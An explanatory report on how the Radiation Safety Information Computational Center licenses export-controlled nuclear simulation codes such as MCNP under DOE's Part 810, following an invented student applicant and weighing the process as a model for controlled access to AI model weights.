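# How RSICC licenses export-controlled nuclear codes, and what this offers as a model for access to AI model weights

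## RSICC, the codes it distributes and why they are controlled

The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) is an office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that collects nuclear software and data, tests them, and distributes them to scientists, engineers and students. It opened in 1962 as an information centre on shielding, the materials that stop radiation. Its website now lists a wider range of subjects, including criticality safety (the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions), waste management, radiation doses in medicine and the shielding of spacecraft. UT-Battelle, the contractor that manages the laboratory for the US Department of Energy (DOE), runs the centre. The software is unclassified, but users must apply by name, tell RSICC what they mean to calculate, and sign an agreement not to pass the software on.

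Much of RSICC's money comes from the federal government. Its director, Timothy Valentine, named six major sponsors in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2023). Three are part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation: its criticality safety programme, its nonproliferation research office and Naval Reactors. The others are DOE's Offices of Nuclear Energy and Science and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil reactors. Researchers supported by a sponsor pay no fee. In 2020 the sponsors, unwilling to subsidise private organisations and the general public, told RSICC to recover its full costs from customers outside their programmes. Besides helping to pay for distribution, NNSA pays Los Alamos National Laboratory to develop RSICC's most popular code and administers the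 regulation that determines who may have a copy.

RSICC holds more than 2,000 packages, most of them written by outside developers. In one month's newsletter, RSICC (2025) announced COBRA-SFS, a code from Pacific Northwest Laboratory that predicts temperatures in stored spent fuel, and KRAKEN, a reactor-modelling system from VTT, Finland's technical research centre. RSICC may give KRAKEN only to citizens of approved countries who are also located in approved countries, for research and education, and never for a military purpose. RSICC therefore enforces restrictions set by other owners as well as by the US government. Labels in its catalogue show these restrictions. Some packages are for US agencies and their contractors only, some for distribution within the United States, some for US universities, and some are marked "810", after the DOE regulation described below.

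### What the codes compute

The most requested package is MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle), the Los Alamos code that simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles travel through matter. RSICC is its sole distributor. A "Monte Carlo" code simulates particles one at a time, uses random numbers to determine what happens to each, and counts the outcomes, rather than solving an equation for the average behaviour of all the particles.

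A small example shows the method. Take a shield 10 cm thick, made of a material in which a neutron travels 2 cm on average before it hits an atom, and suppose that half of all such collisions absorb the neutron. The program starts a neutron at the front face and draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1. The distance to the first collision is

s = −2 ln ξ centimetres,

so a draw of 0.30 puts the collision 2.4 cm into the shield. A second draw settles what happens there. Below 0.5 the atom absorbs the neutron and its history ends; otherwise the neutron flies off in a new random direction, and the program draws a fresh distance. This goes on until the neutron disappears, bounces back out of the front, or emerges on the far side. If n neutrons out of N emerge, the estimated fraction that penetrates is T = n/N, with a relative error of about √((1 − T)/(TN)).

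For this shield T is roughly one in a hundred, so ten thousand histories yield about a hundred survivors and an error near 10 per cent. Reducing the error to 1 per cent takes a million histories. If a thicker shield lets through one neutron in a million, a run of ten thousand will usually record none, so serious codes include methods that concentrate the computing on the rare particles that matter and then correct the count for the resulting bias.

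MCNP does the same thing for real three-dimensional objects, using measured data on how each material behaves at each particle energy. It can also follow a chain reaction by tracking the new neutrons released each time a neutron splits a nucleus. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. A criticality safety engineer uses the calculation to show that k for a rack of fuel containers stays safely below 1, even if the room floods.

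Los Alamos updates MCNP over time, and RSICC licenses each version separately. According to *The MCNP®6 code* (2025), Los Alamos merged two older codes, MCNP5 and MCNPX, into MCNP6, issued the first production version in 2013, and released new versions in 2014, 2018 and 2023. An update, 6.3.1, has since come out.

SCALE, the second most requested package, is Oak Ridge's suite of codes. According to RSICC (2026), it covers criticality safety, reactor physics and shielding, and calculates which radioactive substances build up in used fuel and how much errors in the nuclear data affect a result. RELAP models the flow of water, steam and heat through a reactor's cooling system, especially in accidents such as a broken pipe, which helps engineers judge whether the fuel would stay cool enough.

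These programs all exist as source code, which people can read and change, and as an executable, the compiled version that users can run but cannot easily alter. RSICC supplies the executable of MCNP or SCALE unless the applicant explains why they need the source code.

### Why unclassified codes count as dual-use

The physics in these codes is in textbooks, and most of their users work on safety or peaceful designs, but the calculation is the same whatever its purpose. A program that finds k for a rack of fuel containers can also find it for other arrangements of the same metal. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.1 Release Notes* lists radiation health protection, criticality safety and nuclear weapons effects together as applications. Valentine's slides describe modelling tools in general as enabling technologies, with peaceful and military uses in the design, development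 and analysis of nuclear technology.

Los Alamos also describes MCNP's predictions as a replacement for experiments that are expensive or impossible to perform. Hospitals and reactor companies want the code for this reason. This is also the best argument for controlling it, since a government with a secret weapons programme has every reason to avoid experiments that others might detect. The strength of that argument depends on how much a tested, well-documented code adds to what a capable physics group could write or obtain elsewhere. Controls that slow such a group only a little still place their full burden on students and safety engineers.

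In *Knowledge Management*, an earlier paper with figures up to 2016, Valentine described RSICC's dilemma between sharing nuclear technology openly and keeping it from nefarious uses. Demand for the software had nearly doubled since 2009, partly because experimental facilities had become scarcer and more expensive. A growing number of the people requesting it were foreign. For some of them, RSICC offered a secure cloud server on which approved users run a code without receiving a copy.

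Four federal departments have rules that bear on RSICC's decisions:

- DOE applies 10 CFR Part 810, on nuclear technology and assistance to foreign atomic energy activities.
- The Commerce Department applies the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use technology in general.
- The State Department applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items, nuclear weapons among them, and also imposes sanctions over proliferation.
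- The Treasury enforces sanctions on countries, organisations and individuals; Valentine's 2023 list of countries was Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

Part 810 is the most important rule for MCNP. It is based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and covers direct or indirect help with producing special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the United States. DOE treats software as a form of such help. The approval a person needs depends on citizenship, location and intended use. Appendix A of the regulation lists the countries to which most transfers need no advance approval. Packages outside Part 810 generally come under the Commerce rules.

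A code can come under Part 810 long after its release. RSICC dates DOE's assertion of control over SCALE to February 2023 and applies it to every version, including old ones. That date is not entirely certain, because slides from February 2024 (Valentine 2024, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*) still described the assertion as under consideration, with a formal letter from NNSA expected soon. By then, RSICC had distributed more than 10,000 copies of SCALE since 2010. New restrictions could limit what holders were allowed to do with those copies but could not undo their distribution.

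### How much RSICC distributes, and to whom

Over its first 60 years, RSICC distributed more than 150,000 packages of software and data. It counts over 15,000 active customers in more than 100 countries, though in the earlier paper "active" covered anyone who had asked for or received software since 2005.

The number of packages RSICC sent rose from 3,861 in fiscal 2023, which ended that September, to 5,027 in fiscal 2024, according to the December 2024 slides *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2024). The MCNP and SCALE figures below are sums of the quarterly counts.

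| Packages sent | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All packages | 3,861 | 5,027 |
| To universities | 1,484 | 1,530 |
| MCNP | 1,682 | 3,029 |
| SCALE | 972 | 1,004 |

MCNP accounts for the whole increase, and university demand hardly changed. RSICC distributed 1,216 copies of MCNP from October to December 2023. Valentine names new releases as one cause of rising demand. MCNP 6.3 had come out that year, and existing users had to apply again because a licence covers only one version. This probably explains much of the surge.

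Distribution looks calmer in fiscal 2025, at least in the second half. The Nuclear Criticality Safety Program's *NCSP Quarterly Progress Report (FY-2025 Q3)* (2025) reports that RSICC distributed 1,031 packages from April to June, 423 of them MCNP. The program's *FY2025 4th Quarter Reports* (2025) give 1,242 packages for July to September, 602 of them MCNP. The six-month total of 1,025 copies of MCNP is close to the 1,081 distributed in the same months a year earlier. Universities made 1,626 requests over the full year. The monthly figures for MCNP copies sent to universities add up to 915 (the printed total of 815 is an addition error), and nearly half of those went out in February and September, which suggests that whole classes apply near the start of term.

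Valentine found that most of RSICC's customers were students at US universities, and by 2024 some 266 universities had obtained software from it. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), a conference paper from Oak Ridge, reports that about 50 per cent of MCNP copies went to US universities and sponsored organisations combined, over 27 per cent to foreign organisations, and over 22 per cent to other domestic ones. Between 2010 and December 2024, RSICC sent out more than 28,000 copies of MCNP.

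The foreign share is smaller across the whole catalogue. Valentine's table of the leading countries over a decade lists 44,381 packages for the United States, 1,746 for Canada, 1,211 for France, 1,072 for England and 989 for South Korea. The United States accounts for roughly five-sixths of the packages among the 23 countries listed. These counts are a better guide to proportions than to totals, because they imply more than 5,000 packages a year, while the same slides give a figure of nearly 4,000.

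### Model weights and structured access

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as ordinary files, often very large ones. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model or train it further, including to remove its safeguards. Because they can be modified this way, weights are more like a nuclear code's source than its executable. Structured access means giving chosen users controlled use of an AI model instead of releasing it to everyone or to no one. It usually takes the form of hosted access, in which the model stays on the computers of its developer or another trusted party and users send it requests.

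Hosted access does not work for some people, such as researchers who need to examine or alter the weights themselves. Somebody must decide whether to give them a copy, and on what terms. RSICC routinely makes that kind of decision. The codes it distributes, like model weights, are files that cost almost nothing to copy, that many people want for good reasons, and that a few could misuse. RSICC sends copies to the people it approves and reserves the secure server for some of the people it will not give a copy.

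RSICC distributes five thousand packages a year, or about twenty each working day, few enough for staff to read what each applicant wrote. A popular open model can be downloaded millions of times, so an office like RSICC could not replace open release without shutting out most of the people who now benefit from it. It could more plausibly handle a small number of models for a few thousand known researchers, provided they kept to their agreements once they had the files on their own machines.

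## How a user obtains MCNP, from registration to disposal

Hannah Doyle is an invented applicant whose case follows RSICC's published procedure. She is a US citizen and a doctoral student in nuclear engineering at a US university. Her thesis is about dry storage casks, the steel and concrete containers in which power companies keep used reactor fuel. She needs the executable of MCNP6.3.1 to find out whether a different concrete would allow a thinner wall without raising the radiation dose outside. She must first register with RSICC as a customer. To request the package, she must then accept two agreements and explain in writing what she will calculate.

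### Registration

Doyle has to fill in the registration form herself, because RSICC does not let anyone order software on another person's behalf. She must give her full legal name, with the middle name spelled out, and the full name of her university. She must also give her citizenship, any other citizenships, any permanent residency and the country she works in. She lists up to three sources of funding for her work, with percentages that add up to 100. If DOE is one of them, she names her contact at its headquarters.

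Her e-mail address must belong to the university. Valentine told users in 2023 that RSICC does not accept Gmail, Hotmail and similar accounts. The postal address must be institutional too, a rule that RSICC (2026) attributes to its regulators. Someone who works remotely may add a second address for deliveries, but only in the same country as the institution, since both agreements are specific to that country. A university address also helps RSICC verify that a remote student is a student there, according to *How To Get The MCNP Code* from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL).

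Universities do not always pass these rules on accurately. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Code Request Information*, a guide for students on a laboratory course, told them to register an address where they receive mail instead of the institute's. This was meant to ensure that students received the discs RSICC posted to the registered address, but it contradicts RSICC's requirement.

Doyle also chooses a four-digit PIN, which she will need for every request. RSICC introduced PINs in 2013, along with electronic forms, to speed up processing. The PIN now replaces a handwritten signature. On a sample MCNP licence, the signature line reads "Electronically verified by PIN". The PIN links Doyle's later requests to her registration, but because she picks it on the same page where she types her name, it doesn't prove that the person who registered is Hannah Doyle.

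### The single-user licence

To make a request, Doyle logs in with her customer number and password. If she has not updated her details in the past six months, she must do so now. She confirms her registration, acknowledges the legal notices, and certifies with her PIN that she accepts a single-user licence and an export control agreement. She can then choose a package and describe her intended use.

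The general version of the licence, RSICC's *Single-User Software License*, dates from February 2015 and fits on a page. MCNP has a version of its own. In both, UT-Battelle, which holds a licence from the copyright owners, grants the user a limited sublicence to use and modify the software, without royalties. RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code*, in a 2018 form made out for MCNP6.2, attaches six numbered conditions:

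1. Only Doyle may use the code, only for the end use stated in her request, and only while she is employed at the organisation named on the form. (The form has a line for "Employer/University", so a student's university counts.)
2. She may not duplicate the code, except for backup or archiving.
3. The copyright owner keeps every right that the licence does not grant, including the rights to copy the code, make derivative works, distribute it and display it publicly. Doyle therefore has no right to give it to anyone.
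4. The Department of Homeland Security paid for part of the development. This is a statement of fact and places no duty on her.
5. She may not use the names of UT-Battelle, DOE or the code's contributors to promote a product derived from it, unless she has written permission.
6. She needs written authorisation from the laboratory's operator to use the trademarks "MCNP" and "Monte Carlo N-Particle". Taken literally, this would cover the title of her thesis. RSICC's 2026 newsletter is milder, and asks third parties to attribute the marks properly to Triad National Security, the present operator.

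A disclaimer follows, under which the code comes "as is" and neither the government nor its contractors accept liability for damage from its use. If an error in MCNP led Doyle to recommend too thin a wall, she or whoever relied on her work would bear the loss.

The general licence encourages users to send non-proprietary improvements back to RSICC, marked with their name and organisation, and expressly forbids any other redistribution of the software or modified versions. The MCNP form has neither provision and relies instead on its third condition, which reserves derivative works to the owner. This conflicts with the form's opening sentence, which allows the user to modify the code, because a modified program is ordinarily a derivative work. The conflict hardly affects Doyle, who wants only the executable, but it could matter to someone with the source code.

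Neither version sets an expiry date or a penalty for breach, lets RSICC inspect the user's computer, or requires the user to destroy the software when the licence ends. The licence gets its force mainly from export law, which the second agreement brings in.

### The change of February 2015

The part of the first condition about end use and employer took effect on 1 February 2015. Since then, a licence has ceased to be valid when either one changes, and the user must submit a new request. RSICC explains in its FAQ that federal regulators had approved some users for very specific purposes, or while they worked for a particular organisation, and that these people might later change jobs or take up other work.

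Valentine, in a slightly different account, maintains that licences had always depended on the customer's organisation, location and end use, and that the revision made this explicit. That interpretation favours an enforcement agency over a user who signed an earlier form and reasonably assumed that the permission was personal.

Under the new wording, Doyle's licence would end on the day she left the university. If she graduated and joined a company that makes storage casks, RSICC would have to screen the company and approve a new request, even though she would be running the same program on the same problem in the same country. If she stayed at the university and added a chapter on ships' reactors, the licence would not cover that chapter.

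RSICC depends heavily on users to report such changes. Los Alamos can also notice them, because people who register for its MCNP classes send proof that they hold a licence. An example published by LANL (2023) shows an e-mail from RSICC that lists a user's packages, with a note that each is valid only while the user remains with the named institution. A registrar can spot a lapsed licence by comparing that institution with the applicant's current employer, though only among people who sign up for a class.

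### The export control agreement

In RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, a form dated June 2016, Doyle promises to comply with all US export control laws, regulations and policies that apply to the software and its documents. She makes this promise in return for the licence, so each agreement depends on the other.

The next provision forbids distribution to any company or citizen of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. It also forbids diversion contrary to US law, which means sending a controlled item to a destination or user that the government has not approved. The form is old, since its list includes Sudan, which is not among the sanctioned countries that Valentine named in 2023.

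Doyle then warrants, meaning that she gives a binding assurance, that her intended use has no direct or indirect connection with three areas:

- military items, spacecraft, satellites and missiles, unless the US government sponsors and approves the work and no foreign party takes part;
- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or their precursors, with no exception for sponsored work;
- activities that the Commerce Department prohibits, including those it bars because of who the user is or what the use is.

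She also gives an assurance that she is not on any of the government's lists of restricted parties and is not a citizen of a listed country. The agreement names the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several departments' lists, and then a series of individual lists. The Commerce Department's lists include foreign organisations that need special licences, people who have lost their export privileges, and parties whose legitimacy the department could not verify. The rest are the Treasury and State Department sanctions lists, and State's lists of those it has barred from the arms trade.

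A section on jurisdiction places MCNP, its derivatives and RELAP under Part 810, and mentions a policy under which DOE reviews requests for any RSICC code from people or destinations outside the Appendix A countries. Finally, Doyle warrants that everything she certified in the registration and order forms is true, accurate and complete. This may be the most useful sentence in either document, because if she hid a second citizenship or invented an employer, she would have broken the agreement even if she never misused the code.

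### The end-use statement

Doyle selects MCNP6.3.1 and the type of computer she will run it on, then writes an end-use statement, as she must for each package she requests. If she wanted the source code, she would have to justify that here too. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, applicants who fill in the student section of the form also enter their professor's name and e-mail address and their course's number, name and description.

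Under RSICC's published criteria, an applicant's statement of intended use must name the type of calculation, such as criticality, shielding or dose, and the application, such as nuclear medicine or reactor design. Anyone who simulates a reactor must also describe its type and say whether it is for commercial, maritime or space use. The statement should cover all intended uses. RSICC wants it in the first person because regulators need to know what this user intends, not what the organisation does in general.

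A first attempt might read:

> I will use MCNP6.3.1 for my doctoral research and for training in radiation transport at my university.

The statement is honest and in the first person, but RSICC would reject it because it lacks detail. RSICC does not accept research, training or educational activities as sufficient descriptions on their own. For students, Los Alamos warns that a copy of a course description is not an acceptable statement either.

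This version meets the published criteria:

> I will use MCNP6.3.1 to calculate neutron and gamma-ray dose rates outside dry storage casks that hold used fuel from US commercial pressurised-water reactors. I will model several concrete mixtures and wall thicknesses for the shielding and compare the results with published measurements. The work is for my doctoral thesis. It does not involve military, maritime or space applications, enrichment, reprocessing or any other activity listed in 10 CFR 810.7(c).

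It names the calculation, the object, the kind of reactor the fuel came from and the purpose. The last sentence answers the questions a reviewer would otherwise have to send back to her. One of the model statements in Valentine's 2023 slides is close to her case: criticality safety calculations for the storage and transport of commercial reactor fuel. Another covers calculations on benchmark experiments with uranium and plutonium, to evaluate nuclear data. A mention of plutonium is therefore not disqualifying when the purpose is clear. (Neither model is in the first person, so an applicant who copied one today would have to recast it.)

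A precise statement restricts the user, because it also sets the limits of the licence. A student who describes one cask and later wants to model a research reactor needs a new approval. The sample text that Rensselaer gave its students avoids this problem. It begins with two exact tasks, one of them the distribution of neutrons in a polyethylene cube around a californium source, and ends with criticality, reactor physics and shielding calculations for research and commercial reactor design. Every student on the course would have that last phrase in their request, and it would cover much of the work in a nuclear engineer's career.

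RSICC encourages professors to write statements for their students, reasoning that professors are responsible for identifying what their students do. This saves time, and the statements are probably accurate for a class exercise. But when thirty students submit the same paragraph, RSICC learns what the professor plans for the course and little about each student's intentions, which the first-person rule is meant to reveal.

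### Uses that need special approval

Doyle's cask is ordinary civil work, but a small change in her subject could bring it under tighter rules. Valentine told users that military uses, nuclear propulsion for ships and space applications are restricted or prohibited unless the federal government directly supports them. If Doyle studied how to shield astronauts from a spacecraft's reactor, the physics would be much the same, but she would need government sponsorship and could not have a foreign partner.

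Fuel-cycle activities, the industrial steps that turn uranium into fuel and deal with it afterwards, come under a separate rule. FindLaw's *Activities requiring specific authorization* (2025) reproduces section 810.7 of the DOE regulation. Paragraph (c) lists six activities for which a person needs specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy:

- Isotope separation of uranium, which includes enrichment, or of plutonium, and separation of other elements by methods that could also work for those two.
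- Fabrication of nuclear fuel that contains plutonium, including the preparation of fuel elements, assemblies and their cladding.
- Production of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium, and hydrogen isotope separation by methods with reasonable potential for large-scale use.
- Development, production or use of a production accelerator-driven subcritical assembly. Here an accelerator supplies neutrons to fuel that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and "production", in Valentine's gloss, refers to making weapons-grade material.
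- Development, production or use of a production reactor, meaning one built to make such material rather than, say, electricity.
- Reprocessing of irradiated fuel or targets that contain special nuclear material, usually to recover plutonium or uranium.

The paragraph applies to work or technology for any foreign country or entity, including countries on the Appendix A list. It also covers foreign citizens inside the United States, except lawful permanent residents and certain other protected people. An American engineer who calculates shielding for an American enrichment plant, with no foreign colleague or customer, does not appear to need the Secretary's authorisation under this paragraph. RSICC still requires her to declare the use, because it cannot judge whether a project involves foreign parties unless the applicant describes it. Valentine also warned that some end uses are not permitted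 even for people who live in the United States and work for a US organisation.

### What RSICC checks and what it takes on trust

Doyle's request joins a queue, which RSICC processes in order of arrival. Everyone must pass both an export control review and a nonproliferation review. According to Valentine, RSICC must also screen every applicant's organisation against the government's lists of denied parties and review the end use. Doyle's case should be simple, because she is a US citizen at a US university with a civil project. If she were a citizen of a country outside Appendix A, her request would go to DOE for a decision.

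The checks cover some parts of her application much better than others.

| Part of the application | What RSICC can check | What it takes on her word |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether she can receive mail at a university address | Her legal name |
| Citizenship | Whether she completed the fields | That she declared every citizenship |
| Organisation | Whether it is on a denied-party list | That she will report leaving it |
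| End use | Whether the statement is detailed and the use allowed | That she will calculate only what she described |
| Restricted-party lists | Whether names she gave appear on them | That she gave her true name and is not listed |
| Copying | Nothing, once she has the file | That she will make only backups and share none |

The check on citizenship is the weakest point, given how much depends on it. The registration form has menus for citizenship and residency but nowhere to attach a passport or other proof. RSICC warns that incomplete information may lead to delay or denial, but that discourages blank fields more than false answers. It also says that its fee pays for background checks, which it does not describe, so reviewers may well catch some false answers. A university address is indirect evidence of citizenship, since a university will normally have seen its students' documents. RSICC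 also lets people register as self-employed, and they have no employer to vouch for their answers.

The end-use review has a different limit: a reviewer can tell when a statement is vague or describes a prohibited activity, but a careful liar can describe cask shielding in as much detail as Doyle can. The review is better at catching honest applicants who do not realise that their project needs authorisation. This is useful because someone designing a reactor for a cargo ship, for example, may not know that the use is controlled.

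RSICC also keeps the declarations on file, so a false statement that passes the review can later become evidence. Valentine said that the DOE Inspector General, the FBI and the US Attorney General's Office had used RSICC's licensing records in investigations of its customers.

### Fees and waiting times

Doyle pays nothing because RSICC waives its fee for people in nuclear engineering departments or programmes at US universities. Before 2010 all universities paid, and from 2010 to 2013 only selected nuclear engineering departments were exempt. The waiver depends on the user's department, so if Doyle were writing the same thesis in a physics department, she would apparently owe the standard fee unless one of RSICC's sponsors supported her work.

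Others who pay nothing include staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with their programme manager's approval, people who perform criticality safety analyses for the US government, and people who act only as system administrators. US citizens and permanent residents in the country also get one class of minor packages, the Peripheral Shielding Routines, for free.

For everyone else, RSICC has charged the following since 1 November 2025. The earlier figures are from Valentine's 2023 slides.

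| Type of approval | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021–2023 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard review | $1,000 | $950 | $940 |
| With federal review | $1,250 | $1,188 | $1,182 |
| Secure cloud server only | $1,823.30 | $1,746 | $1,750 |

RSICC usually revises its fees each 1 October, but the November 2025 rates appear to be the latest it has published. It charges the fee for each version of a package, so a company engineer who needs two versions of MCNP pays twice. The fee covers archive upkeep, customer support and compliance checks. Because RSICC must recover its full costs, the $242 difference between the first two rates roughly indicates the cost of the extra review per request. The difference is small compared with the salary of the engineer waiting for the code, but the whole fee may matter a lot to a small clinic or a student outside the exemption.

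Los Alamos says a well-prepared student request usually takes two weeks, and longer when many arrive together. Requests peak in late August and early September, when courses begin. To avoid common problems with student requests, Los Alamos advises students to use their university addresses and apply as early as they can. It advises instructors to write a detailed end-use statement, which they can ask RSICC to look at before the class applies. An error in this template could delay the whole class, and reviewers would have to process each corrected request at their busiest time of year.

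### Delivery and disposal

When RSICC approves the request, it e-mails Doyle and sends a download to her registered address. Until recently it posted many packages on discs or USB sticks, and airmail to foreign customers could take six to eight weeks. It now delivers everything by download unless the user explains why they need physical media, though its announcement of MCNP6.3.1 still mentions a USB stick. The package does not contain the nuclear data that MCNP relies on, so Doyle follows the enclosed instructions to download it from Los Alamos.

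Her university may also restrict where she installs the program. Purdue University's *RSICC License Request* allows licensees to put RSICC software on their own devices, at their own risk, but not on university laptops. Those who want to use Purdue's computers must go through a central server. They submit both agreements, the approval e-mail and the exact version of the package, and the university's export control office reviews the request again. This protects Purdue's systems, but a student can still keep the code on a personal laptop, where the university has much less control over who else can reach it.

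Doyle's licence ends when she graduates and leaves. RSICC asks users who change jobs, retire or no longer need a package to notify it by e-mail and say whether they will destroy or return the software. Those who destroy a disc must break it and send photographs in which the package name is visible. If Doyle then requests MCNP at her new job, RSICC will not complete the request until she sends proof that she disposed of the old copy, namely the photographs and a statement that she has removed the software from her computers.

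RSICC has little leverage over users who make no further requests. If a graduate goes into banking and forgets about MCNP, there is no new request for RSICC to refuse, and the licence does not require the graduate to destroy the copy. The photographs accounted only for the disc, not for anything the user had installed from it. Doyle now receives a download, so she has no disc to break, and RSICC must rely on her statement that the files are gone.

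## Screening by citizenship and country under Part 810

Hannah Doyle's nationality raised no difficulty, because Part 810 does not apply when one US citizen gives nuclear technology to another inside the United States. If a Chinese citizen on a student visa received the same copy of MCNP, DOE would treat it as an export to China, even if the file never left the campus. Export lawyers call this a deemed export. The outcome depends mainly on a list of countries, which DOE has changed several times since 2015.

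### General and specific authorisation

The Atomic Energy Act allows the Secretary of Energy to authorise people to help produce special nuclear material abroad, directly or indirectly, only after finding that the activity will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the Secretary must consult the Commerce and Defense Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) established the present form of Part 810, which gives the Secretary two ways to make this finding.

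A general authorisation covers a class of transfers in advance. The exporter needs no separate permission, but must report to DOE within 30 days of starting. The report includes an assurance that the recipient has agreed not to pass the technology on outside the authorised conditions without DOE's written approval. DOE does not analyse the individual transaction or ask the recipient's government for promises about it.

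The Secretary decides each application for a specific authorisation separately. The Secretary considers whether the receiving country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complies with it, and whether international inspectors have access to its nuclear material. The Secretary also considers how much the technology would add to what the country can already do, and whether it could get comparable help elsewhere.

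These rules cover software because their definition of technical data includes computer codes that "can directly or indirectly affect the production of special nuclear material". The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. DOE controls civil reactor technology because ordinary power reactors produce plutonium as they run.

Part 810 requires a specific authorisation for any controlled activity with a country outside Appendix A. It also requires one for the six fuel-cycle activities described in the previous section, even if the partner is France or Canada, and for non-public technology that is important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants. Whether a student who wants MCNP for ordinary reactor physics needs a specific authorisation usually depends on whether their country is listed in Appendix A.

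### From a list of restricted countries to a list of approved ones

Before 2015, Part 810 listed the countries that needed case-by-case review and gave every other country general authorisation by default. The 1986 version listed 73 countries, by DOE's count. The 2015 rule listed approved destinations instead, and the number of countries needing specific authorisation rose by a net 74.

DOE argued that the world had changed since the original rule, with new countries and new threats in places that had little ability to manage them. Under a list of restricted countries, a new state is approved by default until somebody notices a problem, whereas a list of approved countries requires the Secretary to make a finding first. DOE expected few extra applications, because the countries affected had no civil nuclear programmes and no plans for any soon. That forecast is reasonable for reactor sales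 but weaker for software, since a student from a country with no reactors can still enrol in nuclear engineering in the United States.

According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Expected Changes to Generally Authorized Countries in 10 CFR Part 810* (2022), to be on the list a country must have a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and raise no other policy or security concern. Such an agreement is called a "123 agreement", after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. China and Russia have 123 agreements but are not on the list.

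In practice DOE has been more flexible than this. Norway's agreement had expired by 2015, but DOE kept Norway on the list because the two governments were negotiating a renewal. Thailand's agreement had expired too, and DOE dropped Thailand from the draft list because nobody had decided whether to renew. DOE listed Mexico and Chile only for activities under particular agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

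The list did not change again for eight years. A new agreement with Mexico took effect in November 2022, and the following month the Secretary lifted the limit on Mexico and removed Colombia and Egypt, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, the rule that amended the appendix. Morgan Lewis, in *DOE Confirms Changes to Generally Authorized Countries Under Part 810* (2023), attributed the removals to lapsed agreements. Lifting the limit on Mexico also meant that Mexican citizens working at US nuclear facilities no longer needed a specific authorisation, which they had needed unless an exception applied.

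The *ADVANCE Act of 2024* has a section on how DOE reviews and amends the list. The Secretary approved the Philippines and Singapore on 4 September 2025, but the printed appendix did not include them until 24 November, when the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) took effect. Anyone who relied on the appendix that October would have turned away a Singaporean by mistake. Thailand was added on 13 April 2026, bringing the total to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

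That total is consistent with the list's history. The appendix printed in 2015 has 50 entries, although the text introducing it gives 51. Removing Colombia and Egypt and adding the three newcomers brings the count to 51, so South Africa, which Morgan Lewis had thought might be removed in 2022, appears to have stayed. One of the 51 entries is the IAEA.

### Six applicants

The table shows how these rules would apply to six people who want MCNP for a civil project like Doyle's. "Copy" means the executable. The routes are inferred from the regulation and RSICC's stated practice, so an actual decision could differ.

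| Applicant | Likely route | Rule that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a US university | Copy | Part 810 does not apply |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence, working in Ohio | Copy | Section 810.2(c)(6) exempts transfers to permanent residents |
| French citizen in France | Copy | Section 810.6(a): France is on Appendix A |
| Chinese doctoral student in Michigan on a student visa | Cloud server after DOE review, or refusal | China is off the list, and DOE treats the transfer as an export to China |
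| Citizen of both France and Algeria, living in France | DOE decides; cloud server likely | DOE considers every citizenship, and Algeria is off the list |
| US citizen employed by a university in India | DOE decides; cloud server or refusal | Section 810.7(a): the destination is off the list |

Part 810's definition of a foreign national excludes lawful permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees, so an engineer from India or Russia who holds a green card is in the same position as Doyle.

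RSICC's export control agreement is stricter than Part 810 for a few nationalities. It bars citizens of Iran and four other countries, with no exception for permanent US residents. An Iranian physicist with a green card could lawfully receive MCNP under Part 810 but still be unable to sign the agreement. Read literally, the agreement would also bar a US citizen who holds Iranian citizenship. RSICC may apply it less strictly than it is written.

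Part 810 has an exception for foreign employees from unlisted countries, but the Chinese student, who runs simulations in a university office, cannot use it because it covers only people who work at a facility licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Section 810.6(b) gives these workers a general authorisation if they are lawfully employed by or under contract to a US employer, sign a confidentiality agreement, and have permission to enter the facility without an escort. Their employer must also report their access to DOE. An engineer from Shanghai at an American power station could qualify.

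The remaining option is a specific authorisation, but the application suits companies better than students. Under section 810.11(b), an employer must describe the technology and the employer's system for protecting it. It must also provide the foreign national's education, work history and visa status, and list every country where that person has lived for more than six months. The foreign national signs a promise not to use the technology for nuclear explosives or any military purpose. DOE gives its consent to the employer, not the foreign national, so a student cannot apply alone.

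Valentine therefore presents the secure cloud server as a way to serve people who would need a specific authorisation to receive a copy of the code. It is probably the only practical way for most of them. DOE received 30 applications for specific authorisation nationwide in fiscal 2020, most of them presumably from industry, so specific authorisations for individual students must be rare.

The outcome is less certain for dual citizens. In the consultation before the 2015 rule, universities and companies asked DOE to follow the Commerce Department, which uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under that approach, someone born in Algeria who later became French would count as French. DOE declined and said it would continue to consider all of a person's countries, case by case. An Algerian citizen therefore gains much less from permanent residence in France than from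 permanent residence in the United States, which takes him outside the rule. A US citizen with a second passport is not a foreign national under Part 810.

For the American in India, the problem is the destination, regardless of her citizenship. She could have had a copy while she worked in Michigan, but RSICC ties its licence to her employer, and her new employer is an entity in an unlisted country.

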